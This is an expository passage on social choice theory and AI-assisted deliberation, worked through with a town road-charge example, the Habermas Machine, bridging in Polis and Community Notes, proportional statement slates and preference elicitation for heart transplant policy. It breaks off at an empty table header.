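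Designers of AI systems therefore have to decide which condition to give up. Revel and Pénigaud describe the choice behind the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method. This method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majorities by their strength. The system's designers wanted a rule that near-copies of a draft could not distort. The Schulze method has that property but does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition.

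In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, the political scientist Sean Ingham (2013) argues that if there are cases with no Condorcet winner, a government that tries to follow its citizens' preferences must do at least one of three things: treat citizens unequally, sometimes pick a policy when everyone thinks another is better, or sometimes drop a policy for a rival just after more people have come to prefer it to that rival. A system that updated the road charge every week from residents' latest preferences would risk doing the third, and residents would find it hard to understand why a charge had disappeared as it gained support.

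### Counting how strongly people care

Arrow used only rankings because he held that comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning". Mackie regards Arrow's theorem as a product of that assumption, which was common among economists. A system with scores that it can compare between people can rank the options by their total scores. This method always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator.

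Adding scores relaxes the independence condition. Under Arrow's version, the town's choice between no charge and a £3 charge may depend only on who prefers which. When a system adds scores, the choice can also change if supporters of the £3 charge come to want it more, even if nobody changes sides.

This solution assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Measuring the strength of preferences in money assumes that £3 matters as much to a company director as to a cleaner. If residents give marks out of 100 instead, a cautious resident's 60 counts as a weaker preference than an excitable neighbour's 90, even if both care equally. More data can show how much a person will give up for something, but somebody still has to decide how to compare one person's sacrifice with another's.

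Even when scores are comparable, the council has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the charge raises enough money for three projects, which are meant to benefit nine residents. Five travel by bus, three cycle, and one uses a wheelchair. Each group has several possible projects, and each project is worth 10 points to everyone in the group it serves and nothing to anyone else.

| Projects funded | Bus passengers, each | Cyclists, each | Wheelchair user | Total |
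|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bus | 30 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Two bus, one cycling | 20 | 10 | 0 | 130 |
| One of each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Maximising the sum of utilities means funding three bus projects, because each adds 50 points and a cycling project adds only 30. Protecting the worst-off means funding one project of each kind, since any other choice leaves somebody with nothing. Proportionality gives each group influence in proportion to its size. With nine residents and three projects, any three residents who want the same thing can claim one project. The cyclists get one project, the five bus passengers get two after rounding, and the wheelchair user, as a group of one, gets none. The Method of Equal Shares, a rule for sharing out public budgets, is one way to apply this idea.

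Each choice is open to an obvious objection. Maximising the total lets five people take everything, every year if their numbers hold. Protecting the worst-off gives up 60 points of benefit to provide 10 each for four people, and it would do so even if the numbers were far more lopsided. Proportionality is a reasonable compromise when there are many things to share out, but it is hard to apply to a single decision, because the town cannot charge a third of its drivers to satisfy a third of its voters.

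The size of people's scores, and how the system scales them, can also change which projects are funded. If a set of ramps were worth 70 points to the wheelchair user, because she cannot enter the centre without them, funding the ramps and two bus projects would give the highest total. But a designer might first rescale everyone's scores so that each person's favourite project counts for 10, in order to give residents equal weight. The ramps would then go unfunded again, so an adjustment that looks like a technical detail would decide whether she could enter the centre.

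### What is lost when people only rank

Many voting systems collect only rankings. In 2006, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced *distortion*, a measure of how much utility can be lost as a result. It is the total utility of the best option divided by the total utility of the option the voting rule picks, in the worst case that the rankings allow.

In a hypothetical vote, 100 residents choose between no charge and a £3 charge. Each resident also divides 100 points between the two options according to how much they value them. Of these residents, 51 give 51 points to no charge and 49 to £3, and the other 49 give all their points to £3. No charge wins the vote by 51 to 49, but it has only 2,601 points against 7,399 for £3. The majority has picked the option worth less than half as much, which nobody could tell from the ballots because they record only which option each resident prefers.

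The worst case becomes much worse with more options. Alipour (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, notes a puzzle in the standard results. Counting first choices has the best guarantee of any rule that uses no randomness, although its distortion can grow with the square of the number of options. The Borda count's distortion has no upper limit, because it can elect an option that many people rank second and nobody values at all. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) reports a rule whose worst-case distortion grows only with the square root of the number of options.

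These guarantees cover the worst imaginable electorate. Alipour considers voters whose rankings follow their preferences with some noise, so that a person who barely prefers one option may well rank the other one higher. In that model, Borda's distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β is larger the more closely rankings follow utilities. This gives about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5, however many options there are. Counting first choices does worse. The noise helps because people who hardly care split almost evenly, so a large majority becomes a sign of strong preferences. It would not help if digital twins removed the noise by always predicting a resident's slightly preferred option.

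The loss is also limited when voters and options have positions and the result is judged by each voter's distance from the chosen option. For the road charge, that distance could be the difference between the chosen charge and a resident's ideal one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that no rule without randomness can guarantee a total distance below three times the minimum. With a lottery, the best possible guarantee is between 2.1126 and 2.13713 times the minimum, but few councils would draw lots between charges for an improvement of that size.

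The town's system was meant to produce a full ranking, but a guarantee for a single winner does not extend to a ranking. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) shows that, even if preferences are assumed to reflect distances between voters and options, no rule can limit the loss from a ranking without some information about how much each position matters. A council that will adopt only the top option should therefore tell the system so.

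A council can also use a computer to find the worst case for the rankings it has, instead of relying on the worst case for every possible town. For the seven residents, this can be done by hand. Each resident has 100 points to divide among the three options in any way that fits their ranking, with ties allowed. No charge does worst if its four supporters split their points evenly and the other three residents give £3 as many points as they can. £3 then has 383 points, 2.9 times as many as no charge, which has 133. £3 does worst if the four give everything to no charge, the two who rank £3 first split their points evenly, and the last resident gives everything to £8. No charge then has 467 points, seven times as many as £3, which has 67. On these figures a cautious council would choose no charge, even though £3 won on Borda points, but it would do better to ask the residents how much they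 care.

### Majorities for the reasons and against the charge

So far the residents have ranked complete policies. If the council instead asks only what they value and takes the facts from a traffic model, it can adopt a charge that most of them oppose. Suppose three residents agree that the town should have a £3 charge only if it will cut traffic and the cut is worth the price.

| Resident | Will it cut traffic? | Is that worth £3 a day? | Should there be a charge? |
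|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | No | No |
| Ella | No | Yes | No |
| Finn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident reasons correctly. Two of the three accept each premise, but only Finn accepts both. In a direct vote, the residents reject the charge by two to one, but a system that took a vote on each premise and deduced the conclusion from the results would adopt it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges.

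List and Pettit considered voting rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgements, treat all people alike, and decide every question in the same way, based only on people's answers to that question. They proved that no such rule always gives a group a complete and consistent set of judgements. To guarantee consistency, a group has to give up one of these properties. It can let a chairperson settle conflicts, let some questions determine the rest, or accept only what a very large majority supports, which leaves many questions undecided.

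In the example, the facts could resolve the dilemma. If the charge will cut traffic, as the model predicts, Ella is mistaken and would support the charge once she learned this. The two methods would then agree, which gives the council another reason to inform residents before it counts their views. But facts will not resolve a dilemma that also involves disagreement about values, as this one would if the charge also had to be fair to people on low incomes.

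| Resident | Will it cut traffic? | Is that worth £3 a day? | Is it fair? | Should there be a charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ella | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finn | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but nobody wants the charge. If Ella now accepts the traffic forecast, she will support the charge, but Dev and Finn will still oppose it for reasons that no forecast can change.

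Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, defends following the premises where a group can agree on them. Citizens need to be able to challenge what a government does to them, which requires knowing its reasons. If the council records that it accepts the traffic forecast and thinks the cut in traffic is worth £3, a driver can dispute either claim, and the council has to answer or change course. If it only counts votes on the charge, its decision may contradict what a majority of its own members believe, and the driver has no stated reason to challenge. Conflicts can also arise between decisions made at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A vote against the spending cut could conflict with the two earlier votes. A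 system that took hundreds of decisions a year by separate counts would keep running into such conflicts.

Following the premises can also be more accurate if each has a right answer. Suppose both premises are true, and each resident has a separate 60% chance of being right about each. Only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% will accept both and support the charge, so a large electorate will almost certainly reject it. If residents vote on the premises separately, each premise will almost certainly win a majority, by the same logic as Condorcet's jury theorem. This argument works well for traffic forecasts, but it is much weaker for whether a quieter street is worth £3 a day, because Dev and Finn may want different things.

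One reason to follow the vote on the conclusion is that deciding by the premises can override a unanimous "no". In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) argues that this is hard to justify when people are deciding about their own interests, and easier when they share responsibility for a decision that affects someone else, as judges do. Residents who will pay the charge and breathe the air are closer to the first group. Requiring a larger majority for each premise prevents such overrides in simple cases. If three premises must all hold, requiring more than two thirds for each is enough. But if a scheme must pass two of four tests, for example, every rule that decides each test separately can override a unanimous view unless it gives one person all the power.

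Nehring also discusses rules that leave different premises to different experts. A machine that takes its facts from engineers and its values from residents follows such a rule. Suppose the engineers think the charge would cut traffic but that the cut is not worth £3, while the residents think a cut would be worth £3 but doubt the charge would achieve it. The system uses the engineers' judgment on traffic and the residents' judgment on value, and so adopts a charge that everyone opposes.

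Another argument for following the conclusion is that people often agree on a policy for different reasons. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), gives the example of legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its religious meaning and some for tourism. A majority rejects each of these reasons, so a system that followed the premises would leave the habitat unprotected. Naming an official reason could also offend people who were content with the result. Somebody also has to choose the list of premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Dev, for example, might be surer that the charge is a bad idea than he is of any of his reasons.

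Pettit accepts that a group that finds its conclusion intolerable may revise a premise, as long as it ends up with a consistent view. He also accepts that a large electorate will seldom agree on a list of premises. A sensible system would therefore compute the results from both the votes on the premises and the vote on the conclusion, and report any conflict to the council. If the proposal is a charge on the residents themselves, their vote on the charge should probably prevail until they have seen the conflict and voted again.

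### Riker's argument that there is no popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker went much further, concluding from results like these that there is no popular will for voting to reveal. He argued that if fair rules pick different winners from the same preferences, a result reflects the rule as much as the voters. Whoever controls the order of voting can choose the winner if there are cycles, and people may vote insincerely to prevent a result they dislike. Observers who see only the outcome cannot tell what produced it. Riker therefore considered "populism", his term for the view that policy should be what the people want, to be empty. He wanted democracy to do no more than let voters remove officials.

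Mackie replies mainly on empirical grounds. He argues that cycles are possible but seldom happen, and that Riker's historical examples were not cycles. Later analyses of real ballots from candidate elections support him. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share was only about 74% in 22,309 polls on a free website.

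*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) used a wider collection of rankings, including races and lists of cities. Some option beat every other in 86% of cases overall, but in only 37% of the city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, no option beat every other, but at least one was unbeaten because of ties. A town's policies may resemble the cities more than the candidates, because parties and campaigns arrange candidates along familiar lines, but nobody has done this for policy options such as bus routes.

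Ingham thinks Mackie overstates the case, because counts of ballots cover short lists of options, while governments often choose amounts of money from an endless range. If the only question is the level of the road charge, and each resident prefers charges closer to her own ideal, the middle resident's ideal charge is always the Condorcet winner. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. The seven residents have single-peaked preferences, and the middle resident wants no charge. Cath's preferences are not single-peaked, because she ranks £3 below both no charge and £8, and her ranking completes the cycle.

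A Condorcet winner almost never exists, however, once a policy has two or more parts that can vary separately. Suppose three districts of equal size are dividing £900,000 of revenue from the charge, and each wants as much as it can get. An equal split gives each £300,000. Two of them can do better by taking £450,000 each and leaving the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the two £600,000 and keep £300,000. Whatever the division, some majority would gain by replacing it.

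Mackie cites committees in laboratory experiments that settled on a decision in conditions like these instead of cycling among the options. Ingham answers that a committee can stop voting while a majority of its members would still prefer something else. His objection is fair if the question is whether the result was the majority's will, but it matters less to whether people can govern themselves by voting, since the committees did reach decisions.

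Supporters of deliberation hope that discussion will lead people to see an issue along one line from less to more. In a 2010 experiment inside a deliberative poll, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that participants' rankings moved closer to being single-peaked. Ingham accepts the finding but notes that the group already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the experiment could not show that discussion removes a cycle. Agreeing on what the issues are would not be enough to put preferences on one line either, because residents who agree that the charge is about both traffic and fairness can still disagree along both dimensions.

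Riker concludes more than his evidence supports. Voting rules that pick different winners can still reject the same option, as they do with the £8 charge. His argument is strongest against the claim that a system has found the one package of charges, exemptions and spending that the people prefer, because a majority would usually prefer some other package to it.

Ingham also argues that Riker's criticism is misdirected. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can block a proposal, which gives people some control over policy whether or not a popular will exists. Elections alone may not give them that control. If only members of one privileged class ever stand, and they all share the same views, voters can remove every official without ever changing a policy. Explaining what is wrong with that requires the idea that policy should respond to what citizens want, which Riker rejected. A system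 that enacted policies based on predicted preferences would depend on that idea even more heavily, because residents could not vote to stop it.

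## Drafting a statement that a divided public accepts

So far, residents have chosen between charges that somebody else wrote down. Free entry after four o'clock was not among them, so no voting rule could have picked it, however popular it was. Fish, Gölz and colleagues make the same point about the 2016 Brexit referendum in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Voters could not pick an arrangement between staying and a clean break, even if it would have had more support than either.

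A system that handles free text can let residents write proposals and vote on one another's, or have a language model write new proposals based on what residents have said. Because residents haven't seen these new proposals, the model also has to predict what each resident would think of them.

### Polis and Community Notes

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan used to gather views on regulating Uber, relies on proposals from participants. A resident types a short statement, such as "charge only during the morning rush", and votes to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, the software reduces each row to a few numbers that preserve as much of the variation in the votes as possible, then groups people whose numbers are close. It doesn't need data on who drives and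 who takes the bus, since their votes will separate them if they disagree about enough statements. It then looks for statements that are likely to win agreement in every group. Selecting statements supported by people who otherwise disagree is called *bridging*.

The table is mostly empty because most people vote on only a small share of the statements. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, predicts the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%.

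Community Notes applies bridging to fact-checks on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X publishes a note if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method under the feature's original name. In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters gave about 160,000 ratings to 15,368 notes, which fills roughly one cell in 720 of the full table. The method predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

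rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a constant for the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the generosity of rater *u*. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is *i*ₙ, which is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. A computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings.

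Suppose residents rate two notes about the road charge. The constant is 0.5, everyone is equally generous, and the computer has placed drivers at +1 and bus passengers at −1. A note that flatters drivers has *i*ₙ = 0 and *f*ₙ = 0.4, so its predicted rating is 0.9 from drivers and 0.1 from bus passengers. A neutral note has *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0, so its predicted rating is 0.7 from both. If 90 drivers and 10 bus passengers rate the notes, the first averages 0.82 and the second 0.70. But the formula ranks notes by *i*ₙ, so the neutral note comes first, by 0.2 to 0, even though drivers are the majority.

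Wojcik and colleagues found that people with different politics were more likely to find notes helpful when the notes were chosen with bridging than when they were chosen without it. People who saw the notes chosen with bridging were also less likely to share the posts the notes were attached to.

### When bridging picks an unpopular statement

Giving less weight to the number of supporters can also help a statement that few people support. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. A rule that ranks statements by their support in the less favourable party picks the second, by 30% to 10%. If the parties are the same size, the first statement has 45% support overall and the second has 32.5%.

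They also imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Each party is united, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other on a couple of issues. A statement that only those two endorse has the support of 1% of each party, while one that every Democrat and no Republican endorses has the support of 100% of Democrats and 0% of Republicans. The rule therefore ranks a statement with two supporters above one with a hundred.

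The Community Notes formula is less extreme. When the two groups' viewpoints are at +1 and −1, its score depends on the midpoint between their ratings, so it would rank the statement with 80% and 10% first. It can still favour the less popular statement when the groups differ in size. Suppose 80% of the 90 drivers and none of the 10 bus passengers accept one statement, while 45% of each group accept another. The midpoints are 40% and 45%, so the second statement wins, although only 45 people accept it and 72 accept the first.

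Bridging is easier to defend for fact-checks than for policy. When political opponents agree that a note is helpful, that is some evidence that the note is accurate and not just partisan. A charge that both drivers and bus passengers tolerate is likely to meet little resistance, but their tolerance is not evidence that the charge is right, nor a reason why 45 people should outweigh 72. A council that used bridging should at least publish each statement's total support next to its bridging score. Revel and Pénigaud also suspect that the Community Notes calculation can produce polarised viewpoints even when the ratings contain no such division, so the groups may be partly artificial.

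### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that participants wrote, while the Habermas Machine writes its own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two specially trained versions of a language model called Chinchilla and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its goal is "common ground", which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler and others, defines as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A group of about five people takes roughly 15 minutes over each question:

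1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model uses the opinions to draft a number of group statements, such as 32.
3. The other model predicts each person's ranking of the drafts, and the Schulze method selects the best ones for the group to see.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same method picks a winner.
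5. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the machine uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, which go through the same steps.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election in step 3 did more than any other part of the machine to produce statements that people endorsed.

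To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group as a mediator and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after an adjustment for length.

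This shows that the machine can beat an amateur's first draft. The mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed more important, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

Criticism improved the machine's statements. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised version to the first. People might favour a statement simply because they had just worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants and gave the machine the criticisms in only some cases. The groups ranked the statements higher when the machine's input included the criticisms.

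The procedure also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two sets showed similar changes. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other views does not alone explain the effect. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

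The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most such assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so the new opinions were not necessarily better informed. If a group is wrong about where the road-charge money goes, the machine may repeat the error in a well-written statement.

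### Minority views in small groups and large ones

A mediator that seeks approval could gain it by favouring the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by using a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. People's opinions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

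Those groups had about five people, but a council may receive thousands of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised larger collections of opinions. The researchers trained a small scoring model on 3,600 human assessments of summaries and used it to rate, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. For two questions, they collected 1,000 opinions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model's summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than the other writers. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives.

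The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the effect is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's own. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt alone in their view held a common one, and many with rare arguments did not know it. A council therefore could not find the overlooked opinions just by asking residents whether they feel outnumbered.

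The summaries also stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to work from, though newer models may make better use of larger collections. The summaries did not go through a round of criticism like the Habermas Machine's. The council could add one by sending its summary back to the people who wrote the comments and asking what it left out.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes another way to handle large numbers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then across the ten tables in each cluster, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand comments. But a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though it has 100 supporters. It would be much harder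 to miss if those supporters sat together, because they would fill ten tables.

### Agreement on very little

Suppose a machine proposes that "the town should balance the needs of drivers with everyone's right to clean air". All seven residents in the earlier example could accept this, because it is compatible with no charge, a £3 charge and an £8 charge. A system that scores statements only on endorsement gives them no credit for ruling anything out.

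*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that pursuing endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Blandness probably doesn't explain why the machine beat the human mediators, since outside raters judged its statements clearer and more informative than theirs. But those statements came from groups of five, who may have had more in common than a whole town. The council could test for vagueness by asking everyone who endorses a statement which charge it implies. If supporters of each of the three options name their own, the statement is too vague to decide between them.

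Some critics object to consensus as a goal even when the statements are precise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that the machine misapplies Habermas's ideas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that people should deliberate to reach a consensus, and optimising for one may conflict with their freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for.

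The designers reply that the machine need not produce a consensus. It could write that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may accept that as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with all of it. For the town, it might write that residents want any revenue to go to buses but disagree about the size of the charge. That would be more useful to the council than the sentence about balance, but it would require different training or instructions, because the published experiments rewarded endorsement.

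The participants in those experiments each dealt privately with the machine and never spoke to one another, an arrangement mediators call caucusing. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. A driver who has listened to a wheelchair user describe a journey into town may accept a compromise he would have rejected if he had only read it, and may be more willing to keep to it.

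The designers accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing, but they argue that people may be more honest in private, where nobody else can judge them, and that a digital process can include many people who would never be included in a face-to-face meeting. They also report that participants usually felt they had influenced the result. Nothing was at stake in the experiments, so it is still untested whether agreement reached this way would survive a real dispute. The designers intend the statements as proposals that people can amend or reject.

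A newer system goes further in the direction the critics dislike by having AI representatives deliberate for participants. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes this because mediators such as the Habermas Machine save the organiser's time but not that of participants, who still have to read, write and come back. With these representatives, residents who never met would not have written the arguments either, and the result would depend on how well each representative predicts its owner. Digital twins have made large errors in such predictions.

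### A set of statements instead of one

If the town is divided, the council may learn more from several precise statements than from one that everybody tolerates. Fish and colleagues designed a process that produces a short list of statements, or slate, in which every large enough group with a shared view is entitled to representation.

With 100 residents and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a claim. The system assigns 20 residents to each statement. The slate fails if at least 20 residents would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below it. A slate with no such group satisfies *balanced justified representation*.

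The process builds the slate one statement at a time. It first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 residents is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 residents who rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, continuing until it has five statements.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 cyclists would all rate "spend the money on cycle lanes" 5 out of 6. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which the process sets any of them aside, so the cycle-lane statement would have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The process picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so everyone it sets aside in that round rates the chosen statement 5 or more. At least one of those people is a cyclist, so the 20 cyclists cannot all rate their assigned statements below 5.

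The guarantee ensures a good statement for only one of the 20 cyclists, and it does not apply to a group of 19. In a town of 40,000 adults with a slate of five, it would not apply to a group smaller than 8,000, so it would not cover most disabled residents' concerns unless others shared them. The proof also assumes a system that always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly.

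Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both tasks. They asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy and to rate five example statements from 0 to 6. The model's predictions of ratings it had not seen were off by 0.93 points on average. It was poor at finding groups of people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used conventional clustering for that and had the model write the statements. The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship.

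The researchers then asked a new sample of 100 Americans to rate the five statements and matched 20 people to each so that the average rating was as high as possible. That average was 5.31, and 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a strong result for five short texts on a divisive subject, but only slightly better than that of a much simpler method. GPT-4o, given the same responses and a single instruction, wrote a slate that averaged 5.15, with 78 people in the top two categories.

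The researchers' own slate did better on the test it was designed for. For each slate, they looked for the largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other slate in the way the guarantee forbids. That group had 5 people for their own slate and 9 for the simple one. Neither reached the 20 needed for a violation, although the search covered only ten statements, not every possible statement.

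The method also partly protects against vagueness. Fish and colleagues require one statement to capture a person's whole view, because they found that counting partial agreement with several statements would lead to a slate of "vague, inoffensive statements".

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the method by limiting the slate's total length and dividing that length in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would mislead the reader. They also work out how the model's errors weaken the guarantee. If the model can misjudge a rating by up to *β* points, and its drafts can fall short of the best available by up to *δ* points, the guarantee weakens by 2*β* + *δ* points, and no method can achieve a stronger one. With both errors at one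 point on a six-point scale, a large group could prefer another statement by three points and the slate would still meet the weakened guarantee.

They tried the system on comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words for the slate. Its slate scored 3.54 out of 6 for how well it represented people, against 3.06 for one that GPT-4o wrote from a single instruction. GPT-4o supplied both scores, and no resident rated either slate. The scoring procedure differed from the one that had helped to choose the statements, and the two procedures' ratings had a fairly low correlation, so at least one must have been a poor guide to what residents thought.

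Fish and colleagues suggest a check that does not depend on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate together with statements they wrote themselves, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the slate failed to represent. This would work well for a few hundred people, though they would have to do some of the reading and voting that the model was supposed to spare them.

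Even after a slate passes, the council would still have to decide whether to charge drivers. Two of the five statements might favour a £3 charge, two might oppose any charge, and the fifth might accept one only after the buses improve. The council would know roughly how many residents supported each position and why.

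## Finding the policy that best serves stated goals

The council could ask residents which outcomes they value and how much, then use a model to work out which policy would deliver them. A list of residents' positions does not show which charge would bring about the results they want, and most residents are not traffic engineers. Because the facts would come from the model, the council would not need to correct residents' beliefs about each charge first.

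In the simplest version, the system chooses the policy *a* with the highest expected utility, where

*EU*(*a*) = *w*₁ × *E*[*x*₁ | *a*] + *w*₂ × *E*[*x*₂ | *a*] + … + *w*ₙ × *E*[*x*ₙ | *a*].

Each *x* is an outcome, scored from 0 to 1, and *E*[*x* | *a*] is the average score the model forecasts if the town adopts policy *a*. Each *w* is the weight residents give to that outcome, and the weights add up to 1.

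Suppose policy A is a high charge for everyone, and policy B is a lower charge with discounts for people on low incomes.

| | Traffic | Fairness | Total if traffic has weight 0.6 and fairness 0.4 | Total if traffic has weight 0.4 and fairness 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

With the first weights, A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 and beats B. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.68 to 0.54. A wins only when the weight on traffic is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The result also depends on the forecast. If A's traffic score turns out to be 0.8 instead of 0.9, its total under the first weights falls to 0.60 and B wins, even though residents' priorities are the same.

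Adding up weighted scores assumes that enough of one outcome can always make up for a lack of another. A resident could not use weights to express that they would reject any scheme scoring below 0.4 on fairness, however freely the traffic moved. Designers accept the assumption because the alternatives require too many questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, whose study of heart transplants is the fullest test of this approach, proved that the number of questions needed to find the best result can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, even for two people, if the only assumption about their utilities is that more of a good outcome is never worse.

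### Allocating donor hearts

The United States has fewer donor hearts than patients who need them. Current policy sorts patients into 68 priority tiers, based on medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what they wanted the system to achieve, then used a computer to search for a policy that would achieve it.

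Earlier consultations on organ allocation asked people to compare attributes of patients, such as whether blood type should count for more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. Someone who wants fewer people to die while waiting may not know how much priority to give a blood type to achieve that. They therefore showed participants two sets of results for the whole country. In one example, the first option gained 9.7 years of life per donated heart and the second gained 10.4, but the second gave transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged areas. Participants chose one or said the two were too close to call.

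The researchers sent the survey to academic communities. Twenty-six people, 14 of them with doctorates, finished it. They answered about 40 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions on average.

Each answer rules out some weights. In the road-charge example, a resident who prefers A to B must give traffic a weight above 5/9. If she also prefers a policy that scores 0.4 on traffic and 0.9 on fairness to one that scores 0.6 and 0.2, her weight on traffic must be below 7/9. The algorithm chose questions to quickly narrow the range of possible weights on six outcomes. The researchers then tested the fitted weights by asking each person ten more questions. The weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding the pairs that people found too close to call. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better.

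The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and then trained a policy on records from January to March 2019. The policy gives each waiting patient a score that combines the years of life the patient would be expected to gain with a correction for the other five goals. A neural network learned the correction by imitating the choices that would have been best in hindsight. The researchers then simulated the new policy, current policy, and a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years, using the real donors and patients from April to December 2019.

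| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Most-years rule | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
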